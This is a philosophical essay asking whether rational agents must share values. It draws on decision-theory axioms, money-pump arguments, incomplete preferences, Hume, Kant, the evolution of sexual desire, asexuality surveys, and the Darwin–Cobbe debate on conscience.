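# Which values follow from rationality, and which from the kind of creature an agent is

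## The question, and the example of sex

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose. Its best-known form is an account of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and wants. Philosophers have long disagreed about where the wants come from. Some hold that people can use reason to correct their beliefs and their choice of means, but not their ultimate aims. Others hold that certain aims or duties bind anyone who can reason, and therefore that all rational agents, human or not, share some values.

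Sex is a useful first case because hardly anyone would say that the desire for it comes from reason. An alien might reproduce by budding, as yeast and hydras do, with a copy growing out of the parent's body and breaking off. It could be as good at logic, weighing evidence and carrying out plans as a human who wants sex for its own sake, yet have no such desire. It could study human courtship for years, predict who would pursue whom, and remain indifferent. Perhaps it would still not know what sex feels like, but lacking an experience is not an error in reasoning. The human has made no error either, because wanting sex is not a conclusion drawn from premises. The difference lies in their bodies and the history that shaped them, which for the human means natural selection. Some humans also feel no sexual desire, and they reason as well as anyone else.

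### What the theory takes as given

crazy88 (2013), in *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introductory guide on the discussion forum LessWrong, divides the subject into three parts. Normative decision theory studies what an ideal agent would choose, one that is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power. Descriptive decision theory studies how humans and other imperfect agents in fact choose, and prescriptive decision theory looks for ways to help them do better. The sunk cost fallacy shows the division of labour. On the normative model only future benefits matter to a choice; psychologists find that people nonetheless stick with a failing project because of the effort already spent; and some theorists prescribe a little training in microeconomics, which reduces the error.

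"Normative" here refers to a standard for choosing well, whatever the choice is about, and has no moral meaning. A descriptive theorist could say a great deal about how humans behave when sex is at stake, and a prescriptive theorist could help a lonely person search more sensibly for a partner, but a normative theorist has no advice on whether to want one. Idealising the agent does not change this, because unlimited computing power removes mistakes of calculation but leaves the agent's aims unchanged. A being that reproduces by budding would not start to want a partner just because it could compute infinitely fast.

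The theory represents an agent's wants with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. crazy88 gives the example of a person with no money who can have a million dollars for certain or a 50% chance of three million. If she assigns a utility of 0 to having no money, 1,000 to one million and 1,500 to three million, the certain million scores 1,000 and the gamble scores 0.5 × 1,500 + 0.5 × 0 = 750, so she should take the million. A second person also assigns 1,000 to one million, but he values each further dollar as much as the last, so he assigns 3,000 to three million. For him the gamble scores 1,500, and he should take it. The two have the same beliefs and follow the same rule, and the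 rule doesn't show that either is mistaken. The axioms behind the rule restrict which patterns of preference count as coherent, but they allow both of these.

An agent can also want the same thing in different ways. Something has *instrumental value* for an agent who wants it as a means to a further end, as people usually want money, and *final value* for an agent who wants it for its own sake. Sex can have either kind of value. The budding being might sleep with a human to seal an alliance, and would lose interest once the alliance no longer depended on it. The human wants sex for its own sake. People who use contraception go to some trouble to have sex without having children, so they do not want sex as a means to children, whatever the desire evolved for.

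Some people may want sex only as a means to pleasure. Even so, they have a nervous system in which sex produces pleasure, and the budding being doesn't. Pleasure is a harder case than sex, because it is much less obvious that an agent could be fully acquainted with pleasure and not want it.

### A test for shared values

"Everybody wants that" can mean that all humans want it, that all evolved beings want it, or that all rational agents want it, and each claim needs different evidence. Psychologists and anthropologists can investigate what all humans want. Strictly speaking, not even all humans want sex. For evolved beings, there is a general argument: creatures that were indifferent to being eaten left few descendants, so we would expect evolved beings to have some caution, whatever their chemistry. This argument also applies to the budding being. But it assumes that the agent evolved, so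 it does not cover an agent that somebody designed or one that arose by a freak accident.

The claim about all rational agents concerns every possible one, so it needs an argument from what rationality is. Observation could not establish it. If every rational being that humans ever met enjoyed company, this might be because they had all evolved in groups. And if humans were the only rational beings in the universe, that would not make their tastes requirements of reason.

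A value is therefore shared by all rational agents only if one can derive it without a premise about the agent's ends or construction. The value humans place on sex fails this test. The argument for it is that the agent wants offspring and its body produces offspring by sex, so it has reason to want sex. The first premise is about the agent's ends and the second is about its construction, and the conclusion does not follow without them. Even with both premises, the argument gives the agent reason to want sex only as a means, and humans do not value it only as a means.

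The test allows the premise that an agent has some ends, since decision theory cannot be applied to an agent with none, but it rules out premises about which ends those are. Facts about the agent's surroundings are harder to judge by this test. An argument that every agent has reason to acquire resources may not mention any particular end, but it assumes that resources are scarce and affect what the agent can achieve. It also establishes only an instrumental value, not a final one. So one has to check both the premises of any proposed derivation and the kind of value it yields.

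A value that fails the test is *contingent*, meaning that a fully rational agent could lack it. Calling a value contingent does not criticize it. A parent's love for a particular child is contingent, but it would be strange to conclude that the parent should love the child less.

### Thin and thick rationality

Much of the disagreement about shared values depends on how much is built into the word "rational". In the thin sense, an agent is rational if its preferences are consistent and it acts effectively on them, even if its aims are appalling. In thicker senses, a rational agent must also respond to the reasons there are, which may include reasons that don't come from any of its present desires.

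The two senses came into conflict in the comments under crazy88's guide. The guide illustrates a principle called dominance (roughly, do not pick an act when another one does better however the world turns out) with a diner named Jane, who prefers an edible hamburger to going hungry. David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering in all sentient life, objected that Jane was irrational because she had discounted the cow's much stronger preference not to be harmed. He argued that a rational agent would give weight impartially to every first-person point of view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, replied using the thin sense. On his account, an agent starts with a utility function, uses epistemic rationality to form true beliefs about the world, and uses instrumental rationality to find the actions with the highest expected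 utility. An agent that does this well is rational even if it aims to produce as many paperclips as possible. He added that Jane has no false belief about being special and has correctly worked out how to get burgers for herself. A perfect altruist would use mostly the same methods of thought, including the same wariness of sunk costs, to pursue a different aim.

A commenter called pragmatist took a position between these two, arguing that if harming cows is wrong, an agent that aims at true beliefs ought to believe that it is wrong, so rationality may affect values through knowledge. This seems right, but, as another participant replied, believing that an act is wrong is different from being moved to avoid it. The thin theory requires only that beliefs be accurate, so getting from the belief to the motive takes a further principle, and the parties dispute whether that principle belongs to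 rationality.

Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "rationality". One participant pointed out that, of two others who were arguing, one used the word for a large set of capacities and the other for a subset of it, so a truth about the large set did not answer a claim about the subset. whowhowho, who defended the wide usage, did not think that settled the matter, because in whowhowho's view an agent that starts with narrow instrumental rationality and keeps improving it will have to move into the wider kinds. That is a claim about agents, so a definition cannot make it true or false. A proof of it would be far more interesting than any result obtained by including concern for cows in the definition of "rational". A commenter named notsonewuser showed the problem with relying on such a definition by asking Pearce why anyone should care about being rational in his sense of the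 word.

Stipulating that "rational" means "effective at getting what one wants" also defines the problem away, since it sets the thick view aside without refuting it. Either side could accept the definition in crazy88's guide. To separate rational decisions from lucky ones, the guide quotes the philosopher Martin Peterson on the Swedish king who in 1700 attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. The decision to attack turned out to be right but was not rational, since a rational decision is the one that the agent has "most reason to do" at the time. Yudkowsky can accept this definition and take an agent's reasons to be fixed by its utility function, while Pearce can accept it and add that the cow's pain is a reason. It makes sense to start with the thin sense, which all parties accept as at least part of rationality, and to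 check whether each argument establishes anything more from there or relies on an unstated thicker sense.

### Hume and Kant

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume gave the classic statement of the view that reason does not set ends. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", he wrote. He argued that reason discovers truth and falsehood, which consist in agreement or disagreement with how things are, but a passion does not represent anything as being so. Being angry is a state, much like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, and such a state cannot be false. Hume allows that people call a passion unreasonable when it depends on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not achieve the end, but he says the fault in both cases strictly lies with the judgement. He therefore concludes, notoriously, that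 a man who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not offend against reason. He says the same of preferring what one admits to be one's own lesser good, which most decision theorists would not. On the more modest view now called Humean, agents must be coherent, but coherent agents may differ in any final value. Hume founded human morality on sentiment and did not infer that it is arbitrary. In his later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he traced the standard of sentiment to the constitution of animals, that is, to the kind of creature that has the sentiment.

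Immanuel Kant took the opposite position in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He says in the preface that the command not to lie applies to all rational beings, not only humans. If it is a moral law, it holds with necessity, so its ground must lie in reason alone and not in human nature or circumstances. This is very nearly the test stated above, and Kant believed that morality passes it. An imperative that depends on your wanting some end lapses when you give up the end, but a moral imperative does not. Since its content cannot come from any particular desire, Kant argues that it can require only that you act on principles you could will as universal law. His best-known example is the person who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the scheme would fail. Kant therefore claims to derive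 a constraint on how one pursues one's ends, together with the status of rational beings as ends in themselves. Later Kantians have tried to rebuild the derivation from the bare idea of agency. Kant never claimed that desires could be derived this way. He held that sexual inclination belongs to our sensible nature, so he and Hume would agree about the budding being. He thinks we can presuppose that every rational being with needs has happiness as an end, but because such beings want it by a necessity of their nature, he refuses to rest the moral law on it.

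## What the axioms of rational choice leave open

The best-known justification for maximising expected utility is a proof that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947, in the second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They started from an agent's preferences among lotteries (lists of outcomes with a probability for each), without assuming that the agent has utilities, and worked out what follows if those preferences meet certain conditions. These conditions are the standard account of coherent preference, so if decision theory favours some final values over others, we would expect them to do so.

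### The axioms and the theorem

Write A ≽ B when the agent likes A at least as much as B. The agent prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and is indifferent between them (A ~ B) if both hold. The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. In a common modern statement there are four axioms, which apply to all lotteries A, B and C:

- *Completeness*: the agent can rank any two lotteries. Either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
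- *Transitivity*: rankings carry over along a chain. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B ≻ C, there is some gamble between the best and the worst that the agent likes exactly as much as the middle one. That is, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p strictly between 0 and 1.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking unchanged. For any p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

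crazy88 illustrates independence with fruit and cholera. Someone who prefers an apple to an orange should also prefer a 55% chance of an apple, with cholera otherwise, to a 55% chance of an orange, with cholera otherwise. The example for continuity is a gamble between a million dollars and death. The axiom requires that at some probability of winning, perhaps 99.9999%, the agent would be indifferent between taking the gamble and staying as she is. Both axioms have critics, and independence in particular comes up again in a later section.

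By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least as high as that of B. This function is unique up to a positive linear transformation, meaning that the functions representing the agent's preferences are exactly those of the form v = au + b, where a is positive and b is any number. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are related in the same way.

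The proof works roughly by constructing the utilities. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. By continuity, for each outcome in between there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. Independence then allows us to replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single overall chance of getting the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher one.

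So the numbers summarise preferences that the agent already had. Critics object that this makes the theorem useless as advice. As crazy88 reports the objection, an agent who can state her preferences among lotteries already knows which one to choose. Whether or not the objection succeeds, it helps with the question about values, because the theorem takes preferences as an input.

### A human, an alien and a short proof

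Suppose a human assigns a utility of 1 to a life with sex, 0.6 to a life with only music and 0 to a life with neither. The 0.6 means she is indifferent between the life with music and a gamble with a 60% chance of the life with sex and a 40% chance of the life with neither. If we offer her an even gamble between those two lives, she will choose music, because the gamble's expected utility is only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Multiplying all her utilities by 50 and adding 10 turns them into 60, 40 and 10. The gamble's expected utility is now 35, compared with 40 for music, so she makes the same choice.

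Suppose an alien reverses the first and third values, assigning 1 to the life with neither, 0.6 to music only and 0 to the life with sex. The even gamble scores 0.5 for the alien too, so it also chooses the music. Someone who saw only this choice could not tell the two apart. But if the gamble offers an 80% chance of sex and a 20% chance of neither, it scores 0.8 for the human, who accepts, and 0.2 for the alien, who declines. Both satisfy every axiom, as does any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility. This includes the budding being, which might assign 1 to music only and 0 to the other two lives. We can't conclude from these numbers that the alien minds sex as much as the human enjoys it, because the zero and unit of each utility function are arbitrary.

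The example generalises. Take any agent that satisfies the axioms, and any relabelling of the outcomes, meaning a rule π that sends each outcome to exactly one outcome and leaves none out. For a lottery L, let πL be the lottery with the same probabilities and the relabelled outcomes. Now define a second agent, who likes L at least as much as M exactly when the first agent likes πL at least as much as πM. Each comparison that the second agent makes is a comparison that the first agent makes between two other lotteries, so completeness and transitivity carry over at once. For continuity and independence we also need to know that relabelling a mixture gives the mixture of the relabelled lotteries:

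π(pL + (1 − p)N) = pπL + (1 − p)πN

This is true because relabelling does not affect the probabilities. Hence the second agent satisfies all four axioms as well.

The axioms can't imply that every agent prefers a particular outcome x to another outcome y. If an agent satisfies the axioms and prefers x to y, swapping x and y throughout its preferences gives an agent that prefers y to x. This second agent also satisfies the axioms, because they don't mention any particular outcome. They don't even require an agent to want something, since an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes satisfies them trivially.

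The relabelling proof assumes that rationality requires nothing beyond the axioms, so a Kantian could accept every step and still deny that anything follows about rational agents. In crazy88's version of the usual argument, the theorem has to be combined with the premise that an agent who chooses the lotteries it prefers is rational if its preferences conform to the axioms and irrational otherwise. This premise makes conforming both sufficient and necessary for rationality. The proof needs only sufficiency, which Kant would reject, since the man who borrows money on a false promise may have perfectly coherent preferences.

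The proof fails if rationality includes a further requirement that refers to a particular outcome, such as a ban on preferring agony for its own sake, because swapping agony with its absence can then turn a permitted set of preferences into a forbidden one. The proof therefore does not refute the thick view of rationality, but it shows that someone who holds that view has to provide a requirement that treats some outcomes differently from others and a reason to think that violating it is a failure of reason. Limits on how an agent may tell outcomes apart would restrict preferences more subtly, and the later discussion also covers them. The proof also does not establish that every agent it describes could exist, which is closer to the subject of Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

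### What the axioms exclude

The axioms do rule out many combinations of preferences. They are usually defended with a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards because of how its preferences fit together. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of an academic in 1955 choosing between three contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers the more prestigious post when the salaries differ by only $500, so he prefers A to B and B to C. But he prefers the higher salary when the difference is $1,000, so he prefers C to A.

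Suppose a man prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with A, and a corrupt dean charges $20 per swap. He pays $20 to replace A with C, $20 to replace C with B, and $20 to replace B with A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. Eighty-three rounds would cost him $4,980, nearly a year's salary. No utility function could represent his preferences, since it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

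One reply is that the academic should see this coming, and Gustafsson agrees that foresight blocks the simple version. If the academic knows that accepting B will lead him to pay for A, he can stop at C, which he prefers to having A and less money. But a different sequence of offers takes money even from someone who plans ahead. The dean first offers to go away for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer him B for A, and if he refuses again, C for A. The academic reasons backwards. At the last offer he would take C, so the second offer is a choice between B and C, and he would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and keeping A for $20. If he prefers A to B by more than $20, he pays, even though he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

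It doesn't matter that hardly anyone will meet such a dean, because Gustafsson assumes that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on which situations you happen to face. On this assumption, preferences that would force you into an irrational choice in some possible situation are already irrational. The argument also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. It doesn't assume that rational agents value money, since the payment can be in anything the agent cares about. crazy88 suggests happiness, moral virtue or Twinkies.

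This constrains the academic's preferences, but it does not favour any of the three contracts. He can satisfy the constraint by reversing any one of his three preferences, and the argument gives him no reason to reverse one rather than another. He may rank A first if he comes to care more about prestige, or C first if he comes to care more about money.

### Selfishness is optional

The axioms don't require a rational agent to be selfish, though people sometimes read "maximises its own utility" that way. An outcome can include anything the agent cares about, including what happens to other people. Imagine a mother and child who are both ill. A selfish mother might assign 1 to both recovering, 0.9 to only herself recovering, 0.1 to only her child recovering and 0 to neither. If we swap the two middle values, we get a mother who strongly prefers her child's recovery to her own. By the relabelling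 proof, if the first mother satisfies the axioms, so does the second. So would someone whose favourite outcome was that both of them stayed ill, which means the axioms don't require kindness either.

The word "utility" causes some of the confusion, because in moral philosophy it has often meant happiness, and crazy88 warns against confusing the two. An agent's utility function only represents her preferences, which may be about strangers. Some generous people may give for the satisfaction of it, but the theorem doesn't assume that they all do. That assumption looks false of someone who wants her money to pay for other people's medicine after her death, when she will get no satisfaction from it.

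Consistency requirements apply to altruists too. Suppose a donor prefers funding vaccines to funding schools, schools to wells, and wells to vaccines. She could pay a fee each time she redirected the same grant and end up funding vaccines again, with less to give. She would have reason to regret this even if she did not care about her own wealth.

### Must a rational agent rank everything?

Completeness is probably the most disputed of the four axioms as a requirement of rationality. The game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, in a passage that *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes to support dropping it. He thought all the axioms describe real people inaccurately, but found this one hard to accept even as a norm.

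Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, describe Patricia, who can become an artist, with creative freedom and no boss, or a banker, with financial stability and regular travel. Neither life seems better for her, but they don't seem exactly equal either, since adding $1,000 to one salary would not settle which is better. If Patricia's preferences follow the same pattern, she has a *preferential gap* between the two careers. If she were indifferent instead, any small improvement to one career would make her prefer it. Collins's *Rationality*, an online text on behavioural economics, contrasts someone who is indifferent, and can flip a coin and be equally satisfied with either result, with someone who is torn between two potential spouses and cannot make up their mind.

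The small-improvement argument against completeness relies on cases like this. Patricia prefers the improved artist's life to the original one, but she does not prefer the improved artist's life to banking, or banking to the original artist's life. If her preferences were complete, she would like banking at least as much as the improved artist's life, and the original artist's life at least as much as banking. By transitivity, she would then like the original artist's life at least as much as the improved one, which contradicts her first preference. So her preferences must violate either completeness or transitivity. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that one could just as well assume completeness and conclude that transitivity fails, so the argument gives no reason to reject completeness unless one already has a reason to favor transitivity. van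 Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such cases reveal incompleteness, and find that the cases need not be a problem for the possibility of rational choice.

Gustafsson defends completeness with another money pump. It is harder to construct than the one for cycles, because Patricia's gap permits trades without requiring them. Suppose that she has the artist's post and that somebody makes her four offers, each only if she has refused the one before, and that she knows the whole series in advance:

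1. Pay $1 and keep the artist's post.
2. Pay $2 and keep the artist's post.
3. Swap it for the banker's post for free.
4. Swap it for the banker's post and pay $1.

At the fourth offer she has a gap between art and banking less $1, so she might choose either. If she refuses the third offer, she might therefore end up with banking less $1, which is worse than banking, and she could not end up with anything she prefers to banking. Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to run such a risk. On that view, she would accept the third offer. Her choice at the second offer is then between art less $2 and banking, and again she might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she might end up with art less $2, and she could not end up with anything she prefers to art less $1. She therefore pays the dollar, although she could have kept both the post and the dollar by refusing all four offers.

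The precaution is the argument's weak point. Patricia could refuse every offer and remain an artist, or take the banker's post for free at the third offer, and she considers neither result worse than any other available to her. She needs the precaution only if she can't count on herself to avoid the bad trades later. An obvious remedy is never to accept something worse than an option she has already turned down. crazy88 cites a 2005 result by the economist Michael Mandler that agents can avoid exploitation by letting their present choices depend on earlier ones. Gustafsson's argument rules this out by assuming that only the options still open should matter to a choice, so he treats an option Patricia has already turned down as a sunk cost.

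*Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) almost reverses that charge. It describes completeness as "neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible" and divides the theory of rational choice into one part about preferences and another about how to implement them. On this account, sticking with the status quo, which psychologists usually attribute to bias, can be an effective policy for someone with incomplete preferences. The article explains the sunk cost effect in the same way. Andreou (2023), in *Disorderly Preferences*, goes further and defends cyclic as well as incomplete preferences against the money pump.

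It seems that a person with gaps in her preferences can protect herself by taking account of what she has turned down, and that calling this irrational requires a separate argument that the past is irrelevant. Without such an argument, the money pump for completeness is much less persuasive than the one for acyclic preferences. Completeness would help Gustafsson, because he argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the standard money-pump argument for full transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete. He also replies to the worry that no finite mind could rank every pair of lotteries. On his view, having a preference means being disposed to rank two options if one compares them, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums.

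Incomplete preferences also cause trouble with gambles, which may be a stronger objection to them than exploitation. Suppose a coin toss decides Patricia's career. The first gamble makes her an artist on heads and a banker on tails. The second swaps these outcomes and adds a dollar either way. The second gamble offers the same chances of slightly better results, so it seems she should prefer it. But however the coin lands, she doesn't prefer what the second gamble gives her to what the first would have given her. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025) argues that she should look at the overall chances and prefer the second gamble. This requires rejecting the rival principle, which permits her not to prefer the second gamble because it is guaranteed not to give her a result she prefers.

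Tarsney and colleagues raise a similar problem about which outcomes are better, rather than which an agent prefers. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people becomes an artist and which a banker. In the other, both become artists with slightly improved lives on heads, and both become bankers on tails. Each person has a better prospect in the second lottery, yet if the two kinds of life are incomparable, no possible outcome of the second lottery is better than any possible outcome of the first. Tarsney and colleagues see this as an argument against incomparability, but they acknowledge that its defenders can deny that a better lottery must have some better possible outcome. Lederman, one of the three, has proved a corresponding result for preferences. If an agent's preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich range of options, the principle that a preferred lottery must have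 some preferred possible outcome conflicts with independence. Lederman shows that one can consistently keep the principle and give up independence. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2024), he asks whether a related puzzle shows that rationality requires completeness after all.

Theorists do not yet have a full replacement for the standard model. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports experimental choices that depart from both completeness and transitivity. Existing theories mostly relax one of these axioms and keep the other. According to the paper, nobody has yet put a model that relaxes both into the form that the standard theories of risk share.

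Dropping the completeness axiom would not make rationality require any particular final value. Many theories represent an agent with incomplete preferences by a family of utility functions instead of a single one, and *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* derives such a family from axioms without completeness. In the usual version, the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the family. Patricia would be unable to rank art and banking, for example, if one of her functions put art higher and another put banking higher. We can relabel the outcomes in all the functions at once, just as we did with one. So a human with incomplete preferences whose functions all rank sex above music has an equally coherent alien counterpart whose functions all have the reverse ranking.

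## How evolution supplies values: sex and Darwin's bees

Natural selection explains why humans want sex. Coherence does not explain it, because an alien who dislikes sex is as coherent as a human who wants it. Selection could in principle have made humans want sex only as a means to having children, but it made them want sex itself.

### How selection produces a desire for sex

Suppose the animals in a population differ in how readily they mate, partly because of their genes. If the species reproduces only by mating, an animal that never mates leaves no offspring, while one that seeks out fertile partners usually leaves more than average. Its offspring inherit the genes that made it seek out partners, and over many generations the tendency becomes normal. The animal's motives affect this process only through its behaviour. An animal driven by lust and one that coolly calculated how to have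 the most grandchildren would do equally well if they mated on the same occasions.

In practice, no early animal could do the calculation. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) points out that before the twentieth century not even humans had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an individual's success in passing on copies of its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who carry them. A creature that tried to maximise its fitness without knowing in detail how reproduction succeeds would have failed badly. But animals could learn from rewards long before any of them could plan. An animal cannot foresee that eating sugary food in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring, but if sugar tastes good it will look for more. So selection favoured brains that found things such as sugar, fat and sex rewarding. These rewards came soon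 after the animal's own behaviour, and in ancestral conditions they tended to lead to reproduction in the long run. When the ancestors of humans became able to reason about consequences, they used the ability to get the rewards they already sought. According to Yudkowsky, this was a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain with fitness as its single aim.

Biologists distinguish a behaviour's proximate cause, the mechanism in the animal that produces it, from its ultimate cause, the evolutionary history that put the mechanism there. Pleasure is a proximate cause of human sex and reproduction is an ultimate one. The two explanations are compatible, but only the first describes what people want.

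Contraception prevents conception but leaves the pleasure of sex as it was, because that pleasure does not depend on whether the act could produce a child. Other animals also follow motives that have lost their usual effect. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin describes a caged squirrel that pats nuts it can't eat, as if to bury them, and a goose with disabled wings that set off on its migration on foot. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported in 1983 that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with beer bottles, whose shiny brown glass looks like the back of a female. The beetles apparently mistook the bottles for mates, but a couple using contraception has made no such mistake, so correcting their beliefs would not remove the desire.

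Yudkowsky also imagines agents who care only about their genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets harmed them. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren, and would kill themselves once they became too ill to contribute more than they consumed. These agents would not need hunger to make them eat, since they would know that starving animals have no offspring. If such agents are possible, sex fails the test for a shared value even among creatures that cannot reproduce without it. The agents could have human bodies and reason at least as well as humans do, yet value sex only as a means to reproduction.

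This account is simplified. Sex at infertile times may have helped human ancestors by strengthening the bond between partners, so not all sex without conception is a side effect. Where contraception is common, selection should favour people who want children for their own sake, which might slowly align human motives more closely with reproduction.

### Creatures that do without

Many species reproduce without sex at least some of the time. Hydras can bud, although they also produce eggs and sperm. Bdelloid rotifers, microscopic freshwater animals, seem to be entirely female, and their eggs develop without fertilisation. These animals show that a lineage can persist without any use for a sexual motive, which makes the budding alien less fanciful. They aren't counterexamples to a claim about rational agents, because they do not reason.

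A creature's desires can depend on its ancestry as well as its present body, so one shouldn't infer too much from how it reproduces. Several species of whiptail lizard in the American Southwest consist only of females, which reproduce from unfertilised eggs. David Crews and his colleagues observed captive females of one such species courting and mounting each other, and found that females laid more eggs when they had a partner that behaved like a male. These species arose from crosses between sexual species and have kept some of their ancestors' behaviour. An alien that now reproduced by budding might likewise have kept sexual desires from ancestors that reproduced sexually.

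In *Asexuality* (2004), the psychologist Anthony Bogaert used a British survey of randomly selected people from 1990–91. About 1% of the more than 18,000 respondents said they had never felt sexually attracted to anyone. Catherine Aicken, Catherine Mercer and Jackie Cassell (2013) compared people aged 16 to 44 in that survey with people of the same ages in its 2000–01 successor. The share who said they had never felt sexual attraction was 0.9% of 13,765 people in the first survey and 0.4% of 12,110 in the second. In the 2021 census of England and Wales, about 28,000 people, or 0.06% of those aged 16 and over, described their sexual orientation as asexual.

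The census figure is not directly comparable with the others. The surveys offered a statement about attraction, while the census asked about identity and required people to write in the label themselves. Someone who has never felt attracted to anyone might not use that label or even know it. The survey figures could also be too low, since people with no interest in sex may be more likely to refuse a long interview about it.

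We also can't use any of these figures, including the 1% and 0.4%, to estimate how many people don't value sex. Some of the respondents in 2000–01 who had never felt sexual attraction had had sex, and some of those who had said they always enjoyed it. A person might want sex for physical pleasure or closeness to a partner without being attracted to anybody, and someone who often feels attracted to people might prefer to be celibate. But we don't need an estimate to refute the claim that every rational agent wants sex, because a single rational person who doesn't value it is a counterexample.

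### People reared like hive-bees

Few people object to the idea that the desire for sex depends on biology. Darwin argued that the content of conscience does too. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts, including affection between parents and offspring, would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as a human's.

Darwin's explanation begins with instincts that make an animal enjoy company, sympathise with its companions and help them. Hunger or anger may sometimes be stronger and lead it to act against these instincts. But hunger fades once the animal has eaten and is hard to recall vividly, whereas the social instinct is always present. An animal with a good memory will look back, compare the two, and feel dissatisfied that it followed the passing impulse instead of the lasting one. Once the group has language, its members can also tell each other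 how to behave, and habit strengthens obedience. On this account, instinct supplies the impulses, and intellect lets the animal remember and compare them. The argument does not apply to a clever animal with no social instincts, so whether a creature has a conscience at all depends on what kind of creature it is.

Darwin thought that such animals could acquire different consciences. Various animals have a sense of beauty, he wrote, though they admire very different things, and they might likewise have a sense of right and wrong that led to very different conduct. As an extreme case, he imagined people reared under precisely the same conditions as hive-bees. Worker bees are females that normally leave reproduction to the queen. They get rid of the males when these are no longer useful, and a queen will try to kill rival queens, including her own daughters. Darwin had hardly any doubt that unmarried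 women who lived this way would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", that mothers would strive to kill their fertile daughters, and that nobody would think of interfering. He thought a bee with a human intellect would still have an "inward monitor" telling it that it ought to have followed one impulse rather than another.

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish philosopher and leading campaigner against experiments on live animals, was appalled. She later recalled that when Darwin sent her the advance sheets of the book, she wrote back that his doctrine would "sound the knell of the virtue of mankind" if people generally accepted it. He smiled at what she supposed he took for fanaticism, but she never withdrew the judgement. She published her response to the book in 1871 as *Darwinism in Morals*. Stone (2022) reprints it with notes in *Frances Power Cobbe*.

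Cobbe accepted that the right act can depend on circumstances. She compared ethics with geometry, in which we can prove that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but must measure two particular fields to find out whether they have those shapes. Similarly, she thought that we know by intuition that we should love our neighbour, but have to learn from experience what our neighbour needs. If nobody needed food, there would be no duty to feed the hungry, and among immortals there could be no murder. She would have accepted a thought experiment in which circumstances altered duties like this. But she took Darwin to mean that the *principles* could be reversed, since what worker bees do to the drones could not count as benevolence on any interpretation. The moral sense would then be equally trustworthy whichever principles it supported. Lillehammer, in *Methods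 of Ethics and the Descent of Man*, quotes her complaint that Darwin had reduced morality to "the provincial prejudice" of a little world, at which better-informed people on Mars would smile.

She also attacked his account of how conscience works. She argued that after injuring someone, people usually dislike the person more at first, and feel affection again only at the end of repentance. She also thought Darwin could explain regret but not remorse. You would feel regret if you accidentally caused a friend's death while trying to save him at sea, but something quite different if you deliberately let him drown out of jealousy, even if nobody could ever find out. These are good objections to the details of Darwin's psychology, but they don't show that the content of conscience is the same for all species, because remorse might have some other natural explanation, and a bee might feel remorse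 for having spared a drone.

Cobbe cited history as evidence that principles cannot reverse. She wrote that some peoples had killed elderly parents and infant daughters for thousands of years because they found it useful, yet nobody had reported that they came to regard it as a sacred duty. Her evidence depends on Victorian reports of foreign customs, which were often unreliable. Even accurate reports would describe humans with human instincts, while Darwin's claim was about creatures that lived like bees.

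Henry Sidgwick, the Cambridge moral philosopher, reviewed Cobbe's essay in 1872. According to Stone's summary, he thought she had misread Darwin, and that Darwin meant only that different acts would promote the general happiness in different circumstances. On this reading, Cobbe had already accepted Darwin's claim, but the reading doesn't fit easily with Darwin's comparison to beauty, in which animals in the same surroundings admire different things. Sidgwick added that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution to the problem of population.

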